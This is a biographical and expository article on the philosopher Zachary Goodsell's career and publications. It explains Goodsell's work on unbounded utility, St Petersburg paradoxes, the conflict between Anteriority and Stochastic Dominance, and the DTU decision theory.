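# Zachary Goodsell: career and work in logic, metaphysics and decision theory

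## Education, academic posts and the ideas the work starts from

Zachary Goodsell is a philosopher at the National University of Singapore who uses formal methods in logic, metaphysics, ethics and decision theory. Decision theory is the study of how value and probability together determine whether a risk is worth taking. Goodsell's main work in it concerns choices with no limit to how good or bad the result might be, which the standard theories handle badly. In a second group of papers, Goodsell uses higher-order logic, which can generalise over properties, relations and propositions as well as individual things, to study questions such as whether the truths of arithmetic could have been false.

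### Training and posts

Goodsell's curriculum vitae of September 2024 lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Queensland (2016) and an honours degree in philosophy from the University of Sydney (2017), along with the University Medal and the Time Prize at Sydney in 2017 (Goodsell 2024). Goodsell's supervisor at Sydney was Mark Colyvan, who in 2008 had proposed a way to compare certain risky options that the usual calculation cannot rank. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) reports with some surprise that its theories bear out much of what Colyvan had written on the subject.

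Goodsell earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California and received the university's Flewelling Fellowship in 2022. The doctoral committee members were Jeff Russell, Andrew Bacon, John Hawthorne, Jacob Nebel and, as external member, the economist Isabelle Brocas. Goodsell credits Russell with sparking an interest in unbounded value, and Bacon with years of mentoring on higher-order logic, which Goodsell calls "now the central tool of all my philosophical theorising". Nebel employed Goodsell as a research assistant in the last semester of the doctorate.

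Goodsell defended the dissertation in June 2023. Goodsell's website gives 2023 as the year the PhD was completed, but the curriculum vitae gives 2024, probably because the university conferred the degree some months after the defence. The right date for the dissertation itself is 2023, which is also the year given on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers.

Goodsell was Bersoff Faculty Fellow at New York University in the academic year 2023–24 and moved to Singapore in 2024 as Presidential Young Professor, a post at the rank of assistant professor. The website still listed this post in May 2026. The curriculum vitae lists courses on reasoning and argument at Southern California in 2021, metaphysics and an introduction to philosophy at New York University in spring 2024, and decision theory and social choice in Singapore that autumn. Goodsell was also a co-organiser of a conference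 on indeterminacy in mathematics, planned for November 2024 in Singapore, and had refereed for eight journals, including *Mind* and *Ethics*.

### Publications and co-authors

By May 2026 the record ran to eleven articles and chapters, ten of them out and one forthcoming.

| Year | Title | Co-authors | Journal or volume | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | What is an Extended Simple Region? | Michael Duncan, Kristie Miller | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | What could make a region of space bigger than a point |
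| 2021 | A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation | none | *Analysis* | A clash between a principle about welfare and principles about risk |
| 2021 | Arithmetic is Determinate | none | *Journal of Philosophical Logic* | Whether every arithmetical question has a determinate answer |
| 2022 | Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin | none | *Analysis* | Causal and counterfactual independence |
| 2024 | Arithmetic is Necessary | none | *Journal of Philosophical Logic* | Whether arithmetical truths could have been false |
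| 2024 | Decision Theory Unbound | none | *Noûs* | Axioms for decision theory with unbounded utility |
| 2025 | A Categorical Theory of Truth | Juhani Yli-Vakkuri | *Language, Truth, and Reality* | A defence of Tarski's definition of truth |
| 2025 | Morality Does Not Encroach | John Hawthorne | *Knowledge and Rationality* | Whether morality affects which beliefs are justified |
| 2025 | Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability | Jacob Nebel | *Mind* | Paradoxes of measure and what they imply for probability |
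| 2026 | Symmetries of Value | none | *Noûs* | What happens to a ranking when all utilities shift, stretch or change sign |
| Forthcoming | Unknowable Truths | Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, John Hawthorne | *Journal of Philosophy* | Against the view that every truth is knowable |

A few of these dates differ by a year between lists, most likely because journals put papers online before assigning them to a volume. "Arithmetic is Determinate" appears under 2021 on the website and 2022 on the curriculum vitae, and PhilArchive lists the paper on simple regions under 2019.

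Goodsell wrote all three papers on decision theory and welfare alone. The collaborations are mostly on other subjects, and the longest is with Yli-Vakkuri, who was not on the committee but whom Goodsell thanks for years of joint work. Besides the papers on truth and knowability, the two have a manuscript, *LF* (2024), which sets out a system of higher-order logic as a foundation for formalising science, and in 2024 they were preparing a book titled *Logical Foundations*. Hawthorne worked with them on knowability and with Goodsell on moral encroachment, the thesis that moral considerations can affect which beliefs are justified. Goodsell worked with Nebel on probability. The paper with Duncan and Miller, on the metaphysics of space, was the first to appear, and Goodsell credits the confidence to publish to collaborating with Miller at Sydney.

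In April 2025 Goodsell listed research interests in logic, decision theory, epistemology, ethics, metaphysics and the philosophy of probability, mathematics and language. By May 2026 Goodsell had dropped the philosophy of probability from the list and added artificial intelligence, though none of the eleven publications is about it.

### The link with the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, was a research institute at the University of Oxford where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people can do the most good, impartially understood. Goodsell's connection with it was slight. According to the dissertation's acknowledgements, which give no date, Goodsell presented part of the work there at an event organised by Christian Tarsney, a philosopher on the institute's staff.

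Russell (2021), *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, a working paper in the Global Priorities Institute's series, draws on Goodsell's result about welfare and thanks Goodsell among the participants in a workshop that the institute held online in March 2021. The abstracts for the first two days of the institute's *6th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* include a talk by Russell but none by Goodsell, so it is unclear whether the presentation mentioned in the acknowledgements took place at that workshop or on another occasion. The institute's list of publications, which includes working papers by outsiders, has nothing under Goodsell's name, and Goodsell's curriculum vitae lists no post or fellowship there. The record therefore shows that Goodsell gave a talk and attended a workshop, but it shows no appointment at the institute.

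The institute closed at the end of July 2025, but its workshop series continued. PhilEvents listed *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* for June 2026 at Oxford.

### Outcomes, prospects and utility

A small set of ideas from decision theory drew Goodsell and Russell to the same puzzles. An *outcome* is a situation specified fully enough to leave no uncertainty about how good it is. Winning a thousand ducats is not an outcome in this sense, since a thief may take them or the winner may squander them. A *prospect* is a risky option that yields different outcomes with different probabilities.

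*Utility* is a number measuring how much a chance of an outcome adds to the value of a prospect. The scale can take any outcome as its zero point and any better one as its unit. For a number x greater than 1, an outcome has utility x if a prospect that yields it with probability 1/x, and the zero point otherwise, is as good as the unit for certain. So an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3, in the sense that a one-in-four chance of the first adds as much as a one-in-two chance of the second. Utility in this sense is neither money nor pleasure. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, and the definition allows for this because the utility of the ducats depends on which risks are worth taking to get them.

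The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A prospect with a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of −4 is as good as a sure utility of 1, because the outcomes contribute 1, 1 and −1. (Goodsell's dissertation prints the answer as 0, but the formula beneath the example confirms that this is a slip.) This calculation assumes that each possible outcome makes its own contribution, whatever the others are. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, Goodsell accepts the assumption in nearly every theory discussed in the dissertation. Goodsell stays neutral there on whether expected utility is also the right guide when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

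### Unbounded utility

*Unbounded utility* is the thesis that finite utilities can be arbitrarily high or low. In terms of chances, this means that for every probability, however small, there is some outcome so important that this small a chance of it outweighs a sure utility of 1. The outcome can depend on the probability, and a smaller probability may require a greater outcome. The thesis therefore differs from the claim that some outcome has infinite utility, since a single such outcome would be enough for every probability. Goodsell sets infinite utilities aside without denying that there are any.

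The thesis has the alarming consequence that some outcomes are so good that it would be right to give up the certain flourishing of humanity for a minuscule chance of one of them, even if an asteroid would kill everyone should the gamble fail. Goodsell grants that this may seem implausible but defends the thesis with an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose there were a limit to how much utility happy lives could add. Then for some large number n, a world with n happy lives would be so close to the limit that any number of further happy lives would add less than a chocolate bar adds to one person's life. Now suppose a coin toss decides which of two worlds exists. If it lands heads, there is one happy person, who may or may not get an extra chocolate bar. If it lands tails, 100n people are born, and either all of them live happily or all but n die painlessly as babies. Expected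 utility would favour providing the bar if the coin lands heads over saving the other 99n people if it lands tails.

Goodsell calls that verdict ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree. But the argument is not a proof, because it relies on a judgement about a case. A philosopher who finds the asteroid trade more absurd than the chocolate bar can reverse the argument and accept the ceiling. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred the ceiling in 1954, and Goodsell counts Russell and Yoaav Isaacs among its recent defenders.

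### The St Petersburg prospect

Once utility is unbounded, a prospect may have no expected utility at all. The standard example goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails for the first time. If that takes one toss the outcome has utility 2, if two tosses 4, if three tosses 8, and in general n tosses yield utility 2ⁿ. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the *St Petersburg prospect* has the expected utility

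1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past every finite number.

Such a prospect may seem impossible. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is a classic treatment of decision theory, held that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that payment need not be guaranteed. The chance of receiving the promised prize may shrink as the prize grows, and the expected utility will still be undefined if the chance shrinks slowly enough. Ruling this out would require showing that the probabilities always fall fast enough. That is partly a matter of physics, and Goodsell would rather not rest decision theory on it.

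If the prospect is possible, *Stochastic Dominance*, a principle that does not mention expected utility, helps assess how good it is. The principle holds that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good, and better if it is also strictly more likely to do so for some outcome. Russell derives this from two simpler ideas: two prospects are equally good if they give each outcome the same probability, and one prospect is better than another if it turns out better however the coins fall.

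If the St Petersburg game is cut off after n tosses, with utility 0 if tails has not come up by then, it has a finite expected utility of n and is as good as a sure utility of n. The full game stochastically dominates this shortened game, because it yields the same utility if tails comes up within n tosses and more if it comes up later. So the full game is better than a sure utility of n, for every n, and therefore better than every outcome it could yield. An axiom of Savage's theory rules this out, and so rules out unbounded utility.

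Stochastic Dominance also distinguishes between prospects that expected utility treats as equal. Adding one unit to every prize makes the payoffs 3, 5, 9 and so on. The expected utility is still infinite, so the two games tie if "infinity" is the only value available. Yet the new game is plainly better, because it is at least as likely as the original to reach any given level of utility and more likely to reach some. It is certain to yield at least 3, for example, while the original has only an even chance of doing so.

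However, the principle does not rank every pair of prospects. In one variant, which Goodsell calls the alternating St Petersburg prospect, the payoffs are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities as before, and the running total of the expected utility alternates between −1 and 0. In the symmetrical variant, a further coin toss decides whether the original prize counts as a gain or as a loss of the same size. The alternating game is more likely to yield at least 4 (one in three against one in four), but the symmetrical game is more likely to yield at least 2 (one in two against one in three). Stochastic Dominance therefore ranks neither above the other, and neither has an expected utility by which to compare them.

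## The 2021 paradox about welfare and risk

Stochastic Dominance leaves some prospects unranked, but Goodsell regards the rankings it gives as very hard to dispute. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2021), he uses the principle to refute an attractive idea about how the value of a risk depends on the people it might affect.

### Anteriority

*Anteriority* is the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, given that they exist, the same chance of reaching each level of welfare. Goodsell takes it from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020), which proves two theorems about combining people's welfare under risk, one for fixed populations and one for variable ones.

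The case for Anteriority starts from welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the people in it. If only welfare matters, and two prospects are exactly alike from the standpoint of every possible person, then neither seems to be better. Anteriority is also weaker than the usual ex ante Pareto principles, which judge people's interests before the uncertainty is resolved and hold that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, because it applies only to prospects that are exactly alike for everyone. Totalists, who measure an outcome by its sum of welfare, can accept it, and so can prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off. It does not require that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

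Egalitarians who care about inequality in the final outcome will object to Anteriority. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a good life and which a bad one. In a second prospect, the toss decides whether both lives are good or both bad. Each person has an even chance of a good life in either prospect, so Anteriority implies that the two prospects are equally good. These egalitarians will prefer the second. They could accept only a version of Anteriority that covers prospects without inequality in any outcome, but Goodsell shows that a slightly strengthened form of the argument refutes that version too.

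### The six prospects

Besides Stochastic Dominance, the proof uses four assumptions. Under *Mix-and-Match*, there are infinitely many possible people, any finite group of them could make up the whole population, with any welfare levels, and any list of outcomes can be combined into a prospect, with any positive probabilities that sum to one. *Transitivity* means that if one prospect is as good as a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is as good as the third. Under *Pairwise Anonymity*, replacing someone with another person at the same welfare level leaves an outcome equally good. *Addition Comparability* requires at least one case in which adding two people at some welfare level to a finite population, without affecting anyone else's welfare, makes the outcome better or worse. For example, adding two people with horrifically bad lives would surely make it worse.

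The argument starts with a population and a welfare level of that kind. For illustration, we can assume that the added lives are good and make the outcome better. There are two endless lists of possible people, Jovians and Saturnians, none of whom are in the starting population. Anyone added has the chosen welfare level, and "four Jovians" always means the first four people on the Jovian list.

| Prospect | Chances of people being added | Why it is as good as the prospect above |
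|---|---|---|
| (A) | 1/2: 2 Jovians; 1/4: 4 Jovians; 1/8: 8 Jovians; … | |
| (B) | 1/4: 2 Jovians; 1/4: 2 Jovians; 1/8: 4 Jovians; 1/8: 4 Jovians; … | Stochastic Dominance, as every outcome keeps its probability |
| (C) | 1/4: 2 Jovians; 1/4: 2 Saturnians; 1/8: 4 Jovians; 1/8: 4 Saturnians; … | Pairwise Anonymity, then Stochastic Dominance |
| (D) | 1/4: nobody; 1/4: 2 Jovians and 2 Saturnians; 1/8: nobody; 1/8: 4 Jovians and 4 Saturnians; … | Anteriority |
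| (E) | 1/4: nobody; 1/4: 4 Jovians; 1/8: nobody; 1/8: 8 Jovians; … | Pairwise Anonymity, then Stochastic Dominance |
| (F) | 1/2: nobody; 1/4: 4 Jovians; 1/8: 8 Jovians; … | Stochastic Dominance, as 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 |

Each possible person has the same chances in (C) and (D). The first Jovian exists whenever any Jovians do, which has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in both prospects. The third Jovian exists only when there are more than two, which has probability 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 in both. The same reasoning applies to everyone else on the two lists.

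(A) and (F) should then be equally good, by Transitivity. But both give a 1/4 chance of four Jovians, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. They differ only in the remaining 1/2 chance, where (A) adds two people and (F) adds nobody. Since those two people make the outcome better, (A) is better than (F) by Stochastic Dominance. If their lives made the outcome worse, (A) would be worse than (F), which would also contradict their being equally good.

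No outcome in the proof has an infinite population, although infinitely many people have some chance of existing. The proof also does not assume that value is unbounded. Even if each extra person added less value than the last and the total had a ceiling, (A) would still be better than (F), because they differ only in the first two people.

Anteriority, however, is hard to combine with such a ceiling. It implies that an even chance of two Jovians or two Saturnians is as good as an even chance of all four or nobody. Under ordinary expected utility theory, four people must then add twice as much utility as two, eight twice as much as four, and so on. Goodsell concludes in the dissertation that, with Pairwise Anonymity, even a restricted form of Anteriority makes overall utility rise without limit as happy people are added.

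Goodsell argues by elimination that Anteriority is at fault. Someone who prefers (B) to (C) must either think some group of Jovians better than an equally large and possibly exactly similar group of Saturnians, or explain why (B) is better when the groups are equally good. The step from (D) to (E) is just as hard to resist, and the first and last steps only split or merge probabilities. That leaves the step from (C) to (D), which makes a real change, because the Jovians and Saturnians exist in different cases in (C) but exist together or not at all in (D). Under Anteriority, this change makes no difference, because only each person's chances, taken separately, matter.

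### Planetary Prospects and Egyptology

Goodsell describes a case called *Planetary Prospects* to show how a choice between (C) and (D) could arise. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, notes the number of tosses, n, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. The representative of Saturn sets the blue button so that pressing it creates 2ⁿ Saturnians. An agent on Jupiter must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ Jovians. Choosing red gives prospect (C) and choosing blue gives (D).

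Red is better if the new lives are good, by as much value as a 50% chance of two more such lives would add, and blue is better if they are dreadful. So the choice matters even though it gives no possible person a greater chance of existing or of a better life. What Saturn's representative has done also matters, although the agent cannot affect it and the planets never interact.

Goodsell uses this against a well-known argument by Derek Parfit. Under averagism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, whether it is good to have a child now can depend on the lives of the ancient Egyptians. Parfit found this absurd because he thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to such a decision. By the same reasoning, research on Saturn should not be relevant to a choice about Jupiter, yet in Planetary Prospects it is. In another version of the case, God tossed the coin and pressed a button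 in the past, Ramesses II once faced a choice like the agent's, and any children created in Egypt lived apart from the rest of history. Goodsell concludes that Parfit's objection is not decisive.

That holds for the general idea that unaffected events never matter, but Parfit's objection can rest on a narrower principle. Russell calls it Background Independence, and it says that adding the same *known* distant events to two prospects never changes their ranking. He notes, thanking Goodsell for discussion, that this is consistent with Stochastic Dominance even if only the number of happy lives matters. In Planetary Prospects, Saturn matters because the number of Saturnians is uncertain and depends on the same tosses and button as the number of Jovians. Under averagism, by contrast, even a known fact about Egypt can matter. A critic can therefore keep the objection, but needs a reason for the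 narrower principle that does not also support the general one.

### Finite Anteriority

The proof gives infinitely many people a chance of existing, so an obvious fallback is *Finite Anteriority*, which applies only to prospects in which a finite number of possible people have any chance of existing. This restricted principle still covers most of the classic problems of population ethics. But its motivation is weak, because the welfarist argument for Anteriority didn't depend on how many people might exist. That argument supports the refuted principle just as well, so it must contain a mistake.

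The 2021 paper reports that Finite Anteriority is consistent with the other assumptions of the proof but does not prove it. In a postscript to the dissertation, Goodsell proves it for the case in which each person's welfare is bounded above and below. Goodsell puts each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and evaluates prospects by the expected sum. With finitely many people, the expected sum is always finite and depends only on each person's individual prospects, as Finite Anteriority requires.

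If individual welfare is unbounded, the problem arises again even with two people who are certain to exist. In Goodsell's example, adapted from a 2009 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, Ann and Bob face one of two prospects.

| Prospect | Probability | Welfare of Ann and Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I) | 1/2 | 2 each | 4 |
| | 1/4 | 4 each | 8 |
| | 1/8 | 8 each | 16 |
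| (II) | 1/2 | one has 4, the other 2 | 6 |
| | 1/4 | one has 8, the other 2 | 10 |
| | 1/8 | one has 16, the other 2 | 18 |

Both prospects continue in the same way, and in (II) a fair coin decides who gets the larger amount. In either prospect, each person has a 1/2 chance of welfare 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of 8, so the two are equally good by Finite Anteriority. But the total in (II) is 2 higher at every level of probability, so for a totalist (II) is better by Stochastic Dominance.

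This could not happen if Ann and Bob each had a finite expected welfare. The expected total would then be the sum of their two expectations, so it could not rise by 2 while each person's chances stayed the same. In the example both expectations are infinite, so this reasoning does not apply. This explains the postscript's other result, that Finite Anteriority is also consistent when individual welfare is unbounded if it is restricted to prospects in which each person's utility has an expectation.

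### The ways out

Restricting the principle in this second way removes the contradiction but makes the principle harder to motivate. If what matters is how a prospect looks to each person, it is unclear why that should stop mattering when someone's expected welfare is infinite.

Bounding individual welfare rules out the Ann and Bob example, but it also limits how good a life could be, however long or happy. It does not help defend unrestricted Anteriority, because everyone added in the six prospects has the same welfare level.

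Denying totalism does not always remove the conflict. Suppose a prioritarian counts every doubling of welfare as the same improvement, so that welfare levels of 2, 4 and 8 have values of 1, 2 and 3. Both prospects then have an expected value of 4, and the conflict disappears. But it returns if the welfare levels are 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, because their values are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Among views that add up weighted welfare, only a weighting with an upper limit avoids the conflict in every such example.

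The remaining option is to give up Stochastic Dominance. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane held that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes need not be equally good. Russell replies that it would then matter morally which of two sequences of fair coin tosses settled the result, which is hard to believe. The other half of the principle, that a prospect sure to turn out better is better, seems even harder to give up, because we rank prospects in order to achieve better outcomes. These replies support Goodsell's choice of Anteriority as the principle to reject, though they do not make it any less attractive.

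### Later uses of the result

Russell applies the result to *Fanaticism*, the thesis that for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of getting some greater finite good is better than getting the first good for certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas had argued for Fanaticism from the idea that distant events should not affect a choice. Russell formulates this idea as *Separability*, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better.

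Russell uses a St Petersburg lottery, W, to refute Separability. W creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Lotteries X and Y each yield one life fewer at every level, so W is better than either. By Separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip can link X and Y so that in every outcome one of them yields a single life and the other yields one less than twice W's number. Together they always yield exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the two combinations are equally good, contrary to Separability.

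This extends Goodsell's point from people to places, without having to consider who might exist. The inference holds if lives count equally wherever they are, and Russell generalises it to views on which any loss in one region can be offset by gains in another. The inference does not show that Fanaticism is false, and Russell does not claim that it does. A version of Separability limited to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still supports Fanaticism, but like Finite Anteriority, it needs its own justification.

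Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, offers such a motive for a different restriction. His version of Separability applies only when the distant events are probabilistically independent of the options. Whatever happens in the distance, the agent then faces the same pair of options with a constant amount of value added to both, so the cases don't differ in any relevant way. But in Planetary Prospects, the same tosses and button determine what happens on both planets. Wilkinson's principle would explain why that case is special, and with Stochastic Dominance it still implies Fanaticism. However, Wilkinson doesn't prove that the three are consistent, saying only that no conflict is apparent. The combination also implies nearly every verdict of expected value theory, which anyone averse to risk will count against it.

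Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* sharpens the clash with two rescue plans that save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, although one gives every person in an infinite row a greater chance of survival. Under that plan, the first person is certain to be saved instead of certain to die, and everyone else's chance doubles. A variant keeps every outcome's population finite and gives each possible person the same chance of existing under both plans, so a trade-off between existing and living well can't explain the puzzle. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" has no determinate meaning in such cases, much as there are two reasonable answers to whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. If so, Goodsell's conclusion that Anteriority must be rejected is too strong. But the suggestion requires two equally good candidates for the meaning of "better", which Kowalczyk sketches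 without fully defending.

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, move the conflict to a world with infinitely many people. In their Social St Petersburg case, a hotel has a guest in every numbered room. Either a single St Petersburg game decides how many units of happiness every guest gets, or the guest in room n gets 2ⁿ units for certain. The game is better for each guest in expectation. But however the game turns out, the sure distribution gives less to only finitely many guests and far more to infinitely many others, so it seems certain to turn out better overall.

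A second case drops the unlimited happiness and uses only cakes. The guests form two teams, each with cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and so on. One game gives a cake to everyone in a single cohort of one team. The other gives cakes to a smaller cohort in both teams, or to nobody. Every guest has the same chance of a cake in either game, but the first always hands out more. Hong and Russell derive from this a general contradiction that requires no numerical scale of welfare.

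Hong and Russell derive a conflict like Goodsell's without giving possible people a chance of existing. Their argument requires infinite populations, which Goodsell avoids, so neither result replaces the other. They are also less willing than Goodsell to say which assumption should be rejected. One could give up the Pareto principle, hold that some people's welfare counts for less than others', or hold that gains to some people can hardly ever make up for losses to others, but Hong and Russell consider every solution radical.

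### What it means for utilitarianism

Some participants in online discussion have gone further and argued that these results count against utilitarianism. Many arguments for utilitarianism derive it from principles like Anteriority. They are modeled on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends to variable populations without assuming expected utility theory. The critics argue that if the principles behind such derivations contradict Stochastic Dominance when stated in full generality, the case for utilitarianism undermines itself.

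The inference is sound only in a weaker form. A theorem whose premises cover finite cases remains valid, and Goodsell's proof does not show that its premises are inconsistent. But the proof does weaken the case for believing them, if that case rested on the general thought that only each person's separate chances can matter. Even then, a totalist can keep the same view of outcomes by saying that (II) is better than (I) and giving up Finite Anteriority. Prioritarians who relied on the same thought also lose its support, so the result does not by itself favour a rival to utilitarianism.

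## Decision theory without limits on value

Anteriority conflicts with Stochastic Dominance whether or not value is bounded. Unbounded utility creates a further conflict that does not depend on welfare or on who exists. Goodsell examines it in "Decision Theory Unbound", a dissertation chapter published as a paper in *Noûs* in 2024. The puzzle is a version of the two-envelope paradox, which Barry Nalebuff presented in 1989.

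### The two-toss paradox

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin over and over. The *first-toss prospect* is the ordinary St Petersburg prospect, which yields utility 2ⁿ if tails first comes up on toss n. The *second-toss prospect* follows the same rule but starts counting at the second toss.

The two gambles seem equally good. Each gives a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, and it does not seem to matter which tosses settle the result.

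But the first-toss prospect also seems better. To see why, we can sort the possibilities by how many tosses after the first it takes to get tails.

| Tosses needed after the first | First-toss prospect, if the first toss is tails | First-toss prospect, if the first toss is heads | Second-toss prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| n | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ |

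In every row, the first-toss prospect gives an even chance of two utilities, and their average is one more than the utility the second-toss prospect gives for certain. Anyone who learned which row was the true one would prefer the first-toss prospect, whichever row it was. So it seems reasonable to prefer it even without knowing the row.

Goodsell derives the contradiction from seven principles, the first four of which come from Savage.

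| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Preordering | Every prospect is at least as good as itself, and "at least as good" is transitive |
| Totality | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other |
| Prospect Richness | Any way of assigning outcomes to sequences of tosses is a prospect |
| Sure-Thing | If two prospects are equally good given some event, their ranking depends only on what happens otherwise |
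| Unbounded Utility | Every real number is the utility of some outcome |
| Stochastic Equivalence | Prospects with the same chances of reaching each level of value are equally good |
| Countable Sure-Thing | A prospect that is at least as good in each of a possibly infinite list of exclusive and exhaustive cases is at least as good overall, and better if it is better in one of them |

Stochastic Equivalence makes the two prospects equally good, and Countable Sure-Thing makes the first-toss prospect better.

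### A ceiling on utility

If utility has a ceiling, the prizes cannot keep doubling, and the other six principles are consistent. Savage accepted a ceiling, and the best reason to agree with him is that Countable Sure-Thing is appealing. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) defends that principle with a story about Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid just $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she was bound to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

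Lin would also have to reject the advice of a friend who shared her values and initial beliefs but had seen the result. Decision theorists often use arguments like these to defend the ordinary, finite Sure-Thing principle, and Russell and Isaacs think the arguments are about as strong when the list of cases is infinite. One could reply that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two players who each choose rationally but together do badly. But that reply would also undermine the argument for the finite principle, which Goodsell wants to keep.

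Russell and Isaacs rule out endless sequences of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, without requiring an upper limit on value. This restriction excludes unbounded utility in Goodsell's sense, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another.

The main problem with a ceiling on value is the verdict described earlier, that a chance of a chocolate bar can outweigh an equal chance of saving a vast number of lives. Goodsell also gives a version that involves only lives. Suppose an even chance of saving k people is better than saving one for certain, and there are n groups of k people. The gamble is better for each group considered alone. But if the value of saving n lives is already close to the ceiling, saving one person in each group for certain is better than an even chance of saving everybody.

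The version with groups seems less secure to me than the chocolate bar, because it infers what is better overall from what is better for each group, and the failure of Anteriority shows that such reasoning can go wrong. However, this example is finite, and no contradiction arises there. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that "timid" theories, which include those with a ceiling, tend to require extreme aversion to risk. Such theories can also make events in remote regions of space and time relevant to a choice that cannot affect those events.

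### Restrictions on prospects

Another strategy is to let utility rise without limit but deny that anyone ever faces a St Petersburg prospect. Jeffrey's reason, described earlier, was that nobody could back the bet. Frank Hong and Martin Smith instead argue that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that agents always know some upper and lower limit on the utility their choices could yield. Someone about to toss a coin plausibly knows that it won't land heads a hundred times in a row. That possibility then has probability 0 instead of 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the expected utility of the game is finite. This strategy is attractive because the ordinary calculation works for every choice anyone actually faces, without a limit on how much lives can matter.

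Goodsell doubts both claims. Even if you know that there won't be a hundred heads in a row, you surely become more certain of it when the third toss lands tails, so it did not have probability 1 before. The same trouble arises with a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, which is very hard to believe, there are infinitely many separate regions that it has some chance of hitting. A gamble could then offer, for each region, a utility of 1 divided by the probability of hitting it. Every region would contribute 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite. Hong and Smith would have to show that nobody is ever offered such a gamble, and it is unclear why people's knowledge about darts should guarantee that.

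### Whether it matters which coin is tossed

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, as well as Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, deny that equal probabilities guarantee equal value. The first three start from the attractive idea that exchanging one prospect for an equally good one should have no value, so the difference between the two should be worth 0.

Suppose someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, which takes n tosses, and then tosses a dime. One prospect pays 2ⁿ. A second pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the dime lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and a third does the reverse. All three give the same chances of the same utilities. But the second and third together always pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2, which is 2 more than two copies of the first. Exchanging one copy for the second prospect and the other for the third therefore gives a sure gain of 2, even though each exchange should be worth nothing. The example of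 Ann and Bob uses the same arithmetic. So either the exchange principle or Stochastic Equivalence is false.

Goodsell takes the exchange principle seriously because a slightly stronger version of it unifies much of decision theory. For instance, it implies Sure-Thing, which Savage had to assume. But it also makes the comparison of prospects depend on facts that people rarely know. Suppose you can play a St Petersburg game with the usual coin or use a spare coin for the first toss. To subtract one prospect from the other, you need to know how the spare coin would have landed. The difference is 0 if it would have landed the same way as the usual coin, but has no expected utility if the two results are independent. With Stochastic Equivalence, you don't need to know how the spare coin would have landed to compare the prospects.

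Giving up Stochastic Equivalence for prospects with infinitely many outcomes does not save Countable Sure-Thing either. Goodsell adds a third St Petersburg prospect that uses a separate series of tosses, and sorts the possibilities by how long the slower of the two series takes to produce tails. If it takes n tosses, both games have finitely many possible prizes and the situation is symmetrical between them, so they are equally good in that case. By Countable Sure-Thing, the third prospect is therefore as good as the first-toss prospect, and by the same reasoning it is as good as the second-toss prospect. But Countable Sure-Thing also makes the first-toss prospect better than the second-toss prospect, so the contradiction returns.

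### The theory DTU

The remaining option is to drop Countable Sure-Thing, which fails in much the same way as Anteriority. Goodsell's theory DTU keeps Preordering, Totality, Prospect Richness, Sure-Thing and Unbounded Utility. It strengthens Stochastic Equivalence to Stochastic Dominance and adds the simplifying assumption that every outcome has a finite utility. These axioms imply that expected utility correctly ranks all prospects with finitely many outcomes.

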